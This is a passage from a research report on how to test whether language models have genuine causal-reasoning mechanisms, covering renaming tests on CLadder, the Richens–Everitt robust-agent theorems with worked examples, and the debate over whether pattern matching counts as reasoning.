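Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable. Confidence remained competitive on MMLU, and on unshifted MMLU questions it beat counterfactual simulation by 0.810 to 0.785. MMLU questions share little beyond their format, so the team could describe only a small part of how the model answers them.

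To apply this to CLadder, researchers would need to know which intermediate result to look for, such as the adjusted pass rate, and find it in the network. They would also need to choose carefully which correctly answered questions to use. If the raw and causal answers matched on every one, a model that compares raw rates would get them all right, and researchers could mistake its raw comparison for the adjusted one. Counterfactual simulation would then predict success on the questions where comparing raw rates gives the wrong answer.

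### Whether a recovered skill was learned

When only the prompt changes, any new ability the model shows was already in its weights. It is fair to say that Xun's first mixed model had learned something it didn't use, even if part of that was a bias towards "up". But what it had learned isn't a mechanism for the task, because the causal part of the problem is deciding that interventions count for more than a conflicting correlation. Similarly, a student who adjusts for motivation only when nobody mentions the raw pass rates has learned the arithmetic but not when to use it.

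Asking a model to reason step by step changes the context, but it also lets the model do more computation. If accuracy rises, the model may have needed the extra computation to work out the answer, rather than failed to use an answer it already had.

Retraining gives much weaker evidence about what a model could do before, since the new weights may contain a skill that the old ones lacked. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a similar worry about probes, which may learn a skill from their own training data that researchers then credit to the model. It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning gains on program questions came from a new skill or from one the model already had. A useful control would be to train a model on questions that use placeholders but have nothing to do with causes. If its accuracy on CLadder's placeholder questions then rose to its old score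 with real names, misreading of placeholders would be a good explanation for the original gap, because the training would have taught it nothing about causes.

To count as having a mechanism, the retrained model has to cope with changes it didn't practise, whether it acquired the mechanism before or during retraining. After Vernier training, Qwen-14B answered 93.5% of CLadder questions correctly when the variables were called X₁ and X₂, as in training, but 77.5% when they were called VAR_A and VAR_B. A procedure that didn't depend on the wording would have been equally accurate with both sets of names.

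## What stable performance can and cannot prove

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This theorem would not establish that a model understands causes just because it passed the test that Qwen-14B failed and answered equally well whatever names the variables had. The theorem requires much more than stable scores on a benchmark, and it uses "learned" in a narrower sense than most readers would expect.

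### The theorem and its conditions

The agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision D and receives a utility U, a number that depends on the decision and on the environment's variables. Its policy is its rule for choosing D. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

regret = E(U | best policy) − E(U | agent's policy)

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, for instance by setting it to 1 or by swapping 0 and 1. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with stated probabilities. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its policies determine a causal model with probabilities P′ that are close to the true ones:

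|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ)

The symbol v is a variable's value, and pa is the values of its direct causes. The bound γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. For a perfect agent, γ is zero and the agent's policies also determine the exact graph. The model covers only variables that affect the utility, directly or through other variables. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

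The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The variables have finitely many values, and the list of variables includes all their common causes.
- The decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect the utility. A forecaster satisfies this and a robot usually doesn't, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents that change their environment.
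- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. If one decision were always best, the agent could make it without knowing anything.
- Whoever recovers the model knows the variables and the utility function, and can tell the agent which shift has occurred.
- The environment isn't one of the rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

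A two-variable example shows how the recovery works. The variables are whether a plant gets fertiliser and whether it flowers, and nothing else affects both. The plant flowers with probability 0.8 if someone fertilises it and 0.3 if they withhold fertiliser. The agent bets on whether the plant will flower, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter who doesn't know the two probabilities can find them from the agent's bets.

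1. Tell the agent that somebody has fertilised the plant with probability q, and has otherwise cut off all its buds. The plant now flowers with probability 0.8q.
2. Raise q from 0 to 1. A perfect agent starts betting on flowers when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625.
3. Divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get the unknown probability, 0.8.
4. Do the same for withheld fertiliser, but replace the cut buds with a treatment that always makes the plant flower. The probability is now 0.3q + (1 − q), and the switch at q ≈ 0.714 gives 0.3.

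The two probabilities differ, so fertiliser affects flowering. Causal graphs have no loops, so flowering can't also affect fertiliser. The experimenter can find the ordinary flowering rate in the same way. If it is 0.4, the experimenter can complete the model by working out that 20% of plants normally get fertiliser, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q ≈ 0.594 and q ≈ 0.656, which puts the estimate for fertilised plants between 0.76 and 0.84. If fertiliser raised the chance of flowering by only two percentage points, the experimenter might not detect the arrow. In longer chains, the experimenter starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards one step at a time, as the LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains.

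The same post criticises the phrase "world model" in the paper's title. The proof shows that someone can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses such a model to decide. A huge table listing the best bet for every shift would contain the same information. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes that the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. So even a full proof of robustness would not establish how a language model computes its answers, which is what "mechanism" means here.

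The post also objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, while the theorem's agent receives a description of each shift. Richens and Everitt reply persuasively that coping with an unannounced shift is harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much as one that is told about each shift.

### How far benchmarks fall short

Benchmarks include very few of the possible shifts. A two-valued variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, swap its values, set it to 0, set it to 1), so the plant example has 16 combinations and a problem with ten such variables has over a million, without counting mixtures of interventions. Corr2Cause had two changes, a paraphrase and a reversed alphabet. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. How much less depends on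 which shifts are missing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two models of the world can fit the same observed data but predict opposite extremes for an agent's preference between two decisions after a shift that the agent knows only vaguely.

Benchmark scores are also averages over a limited number of items, while the theorem requires low regret under each shift separately. A model that is always right under 19 changes and always wrong under the twentieth averages 95%. The recovery procedure relies on unlimited exact queries, and *Math for AI safety* lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem.

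Richens and Everitt count prediction and classification as decisions, with accuracy as the utility, so it matters less than it seems that benchmarks use questions instead of observed decisions. A bigger problem is that a correct answer may not show the size of an effect. The answer to "Does fertiliser increase the chance of flowering?" is "yes" whether the probabilities are 80% and 30% or 51% and 50%, whereas the size of the effect can be worked out from the bets. And if the prompt states the graph and all the probabilities, as prompts in generated tests are meant to, a causal model reconstructed from correct answers would only repeat the prompt. The theorem is about what an agent has learned of one environment, while CLadder tests whether a model can reason from whatever description it receives, and a model could be good at either without being good at the other.

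Renaming doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Fertilising every plant intervenes on the data-generating process and can change the best bet, whereas calling fertiliser "quab" changes no probability and leaves the best bet the same. The proof uses only information from points where the best decision switches, and renaming creates none. An agent that always bet on flowers would be perfectly stable under every set of names, but its bets would reveal nothing about plants.

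Renaming counts as an intervention if we draw a different diagram, in which the environment is the program that writes the questions and the variable names are one of its variables. Even then, stability under renaming shows at most that names don't affect the model's answers, which is also true of a model that compares raw pass rates. Structural shifts don't fit the theorem neatly either, because its local interventions never give a variable new causes. Specifying such a change would require knowing the graph that the proof is meant to recover.

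### Agents that can reach many goals

A later theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that moves between states s by taking actions a. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The error is at most

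√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501.

The proof again uses the point at which an agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door works with probability 0.3. The experimenter asks the robot to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. As r rises, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at about r = 30, so the experimenter can infer the probability from the switching point.

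This theorem requires less from the agent but establishes less about causes. When two variables in a state change together, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with a causal arrow in either direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. This result limits what the theorem could contribute to a benchmark of separate questions that each end with one answer.

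The conditions are probably stricter than necessary. In an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the bound above was useless. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires success only on average, not on every task, and derives a partial world model. Average success is closer to what a benchmark measures, but the result still assumes tasks with several steps.

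### What each pattern of results leaves open

Without a theorem to rely on, researchers have to compare explanations. Different failures can look alike in a model's behavior, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also stresses, and so can different successes. The table lists the main explanations consistent with each pattern of results, assuming the model scored well above chance on the original items.

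| Result | Explanations that remain | Tests that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls under renaming | The model recalls familiar facts. The old names supplied part of the causal graph. The replacement damaged the questions. The model reasons soundly but misreads placeholders. | State the whole graph and regenerate the text from the causal model. Use names that contradict common belief. Train on placeholders in tasks that have nothing to do with causes. |
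| Accuracy survives renaming but falls with new structure | The model uses a rule that fits only familiar graphs, such as order of mention. It has a sound method but makes more errors in longer problems. The balance of right answers changed. | Change the graph while keeping the number of steps the same, then change only the number of steps. Balance the answers within each group. |
| Accuracy survives both | The model has a mechanism. It uses a shortcut that neither change disturbed, such as comparing two stated numbers. It trained on similar altered items. | Use items on which each known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and questions from an independent generator. Look for the intermediate results inside the network, and check whether changing them changes the answer. |
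| Accuracy survives the deletion of needed information | The remaining text gives the answer away. The model memorised the items. It sensibly guesses the missing part. The information wasn't needed after all. | Delete the only sentence that distinguishes two questions with opposite answers. Repeat with meaningless names. Compare with the best possible guesser. |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, Vernier training seems to have both taught models something about CLadder and made them rely on particular placeholders.

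How much a pass proves depends on how likely a model would be to pass without causal reasoning. Suppose a model with a mechanism for causal reasoning would pass a renaming test 95% of the time, and a model that only compares raw rates would pass it 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only 51% confident in the mechanism after a pass. If the raw comparison gave the wrong answer on the test items, and a model relying on it passed only 5% of the time, a pass would justify 95% confidence. Both figures assume that comparing raw rates is the only alternative, but a model using an unknown shortcut could pass both tests.

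### Whether broad pattern matching is a mechanism

Some researchers reject the contrast drawn so far between pattern matching and reasoning, and their best evidence comes from comparisons with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems about cause and effect. People averaged 71%. In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the coffee gets colder, and 79% of people's answers were correct. When stew replaced the coffee, the correct answer stayed the same, but fewer than 1% of answers were correct. People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so inattention can't explain all of them. Many models also did poorly on the same versions.

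To find out what produced these similarities, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They copied each head's activations from versions of a problem with either a different relation ("south" for "north") or a different object ("mountain" for "painting"). In the main model, gemma-4-12b, switching off the heads most sensitive to objects quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to relations did less damage than switching off random heads.

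One argument is that if sensitivity to content disqualifies a model from reasoning, it disqualifies people too. Everyday causal problems depend on particulars, so a system that uses the whole situation may do better than one that reduces it to variables. Patterns can also be quite abstract. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", using little more than the structure of the passage. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) had already suggested that enough data could give a model a somewhat general way of completing patterns. On this view, a rule such as "adjust for whatever affects both cause and outcome" is a pattern with slots for different variables, and a model that has learned it from millions of examples has a mechanism for reasoning.

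However, the experiment doesn't support that last step. It measured which components make a model resemble people, including in their errors, and gemma-4-12b got only 61% right. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less but scored 90% and 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the internals of the strongest models and say they can draw no firm conclusion about them. People can also notice a mistake and work the problem out on paper, which is closer to what CLadder requires.

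The strongest reply comes from *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which defines pattern matching exactly and identifies its limits. The paper calls two fragments of input equivalent if swapping them never changed the output in the training data and at least k contexts in the data show this. A training set's coverage is every input that can be reached from a training example through such swaps. A learner that only matches patterns has no basis for answering inputs outside that coverage.

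Small transformers were trained on tasks of the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where both functions were random tables, so no other regularity could help. With 50 possible tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts. The number of examples needed for near-perfect accuracy grew as the number of tokens to the power 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. Making the network about 20 times larger didn't change this growth rate.

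Their hardest task has the same structure as confounding. A shared input affects the output both directly and through an intermediate value, just as motivation affects exam results both directly and through the revision course. Networks trained on nearly every possible combination still failed to generalise fully. After very long training, one reached 96%, but it represented the same intermediate value differently depending on the shared input. Training on written intermediate steps helped but did not solve the problem. These networks were looking up values in random tables, not adjusting probabilities, so the result doesn't show that language models can't handle confounders, but it is a reason to test them carefully.

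The two sides disagree partly about what "pattern matching" means. Chang and colleagues don't count a generalisation as pattern matching if it reuses one operation at every step or relies on a property that holds for all inputs. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use the term much more broadly. They would probably call a slot-based rule for adjustment pattern matching, while Chang and colleagues would probably consider it something more. In this report, such a rule counts as a mechanism if it works whatever words are used, even if the model learned it from examples. A large collection of narrower patterns doesn't count as a mechanism, even if it covers nearly every question people ask.

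The factual part of the dispute is whether accuracy collapses where the training data's coverage ends. Nobody can locate that boundary for a commercial model without access to its training data. Researchers could locate it by training a model from scratch on causal problems, leaving out whole combinations of graph, query and vocabulary. They could then test whether the model solves problems that no chain of swaps could produce from its training examples.
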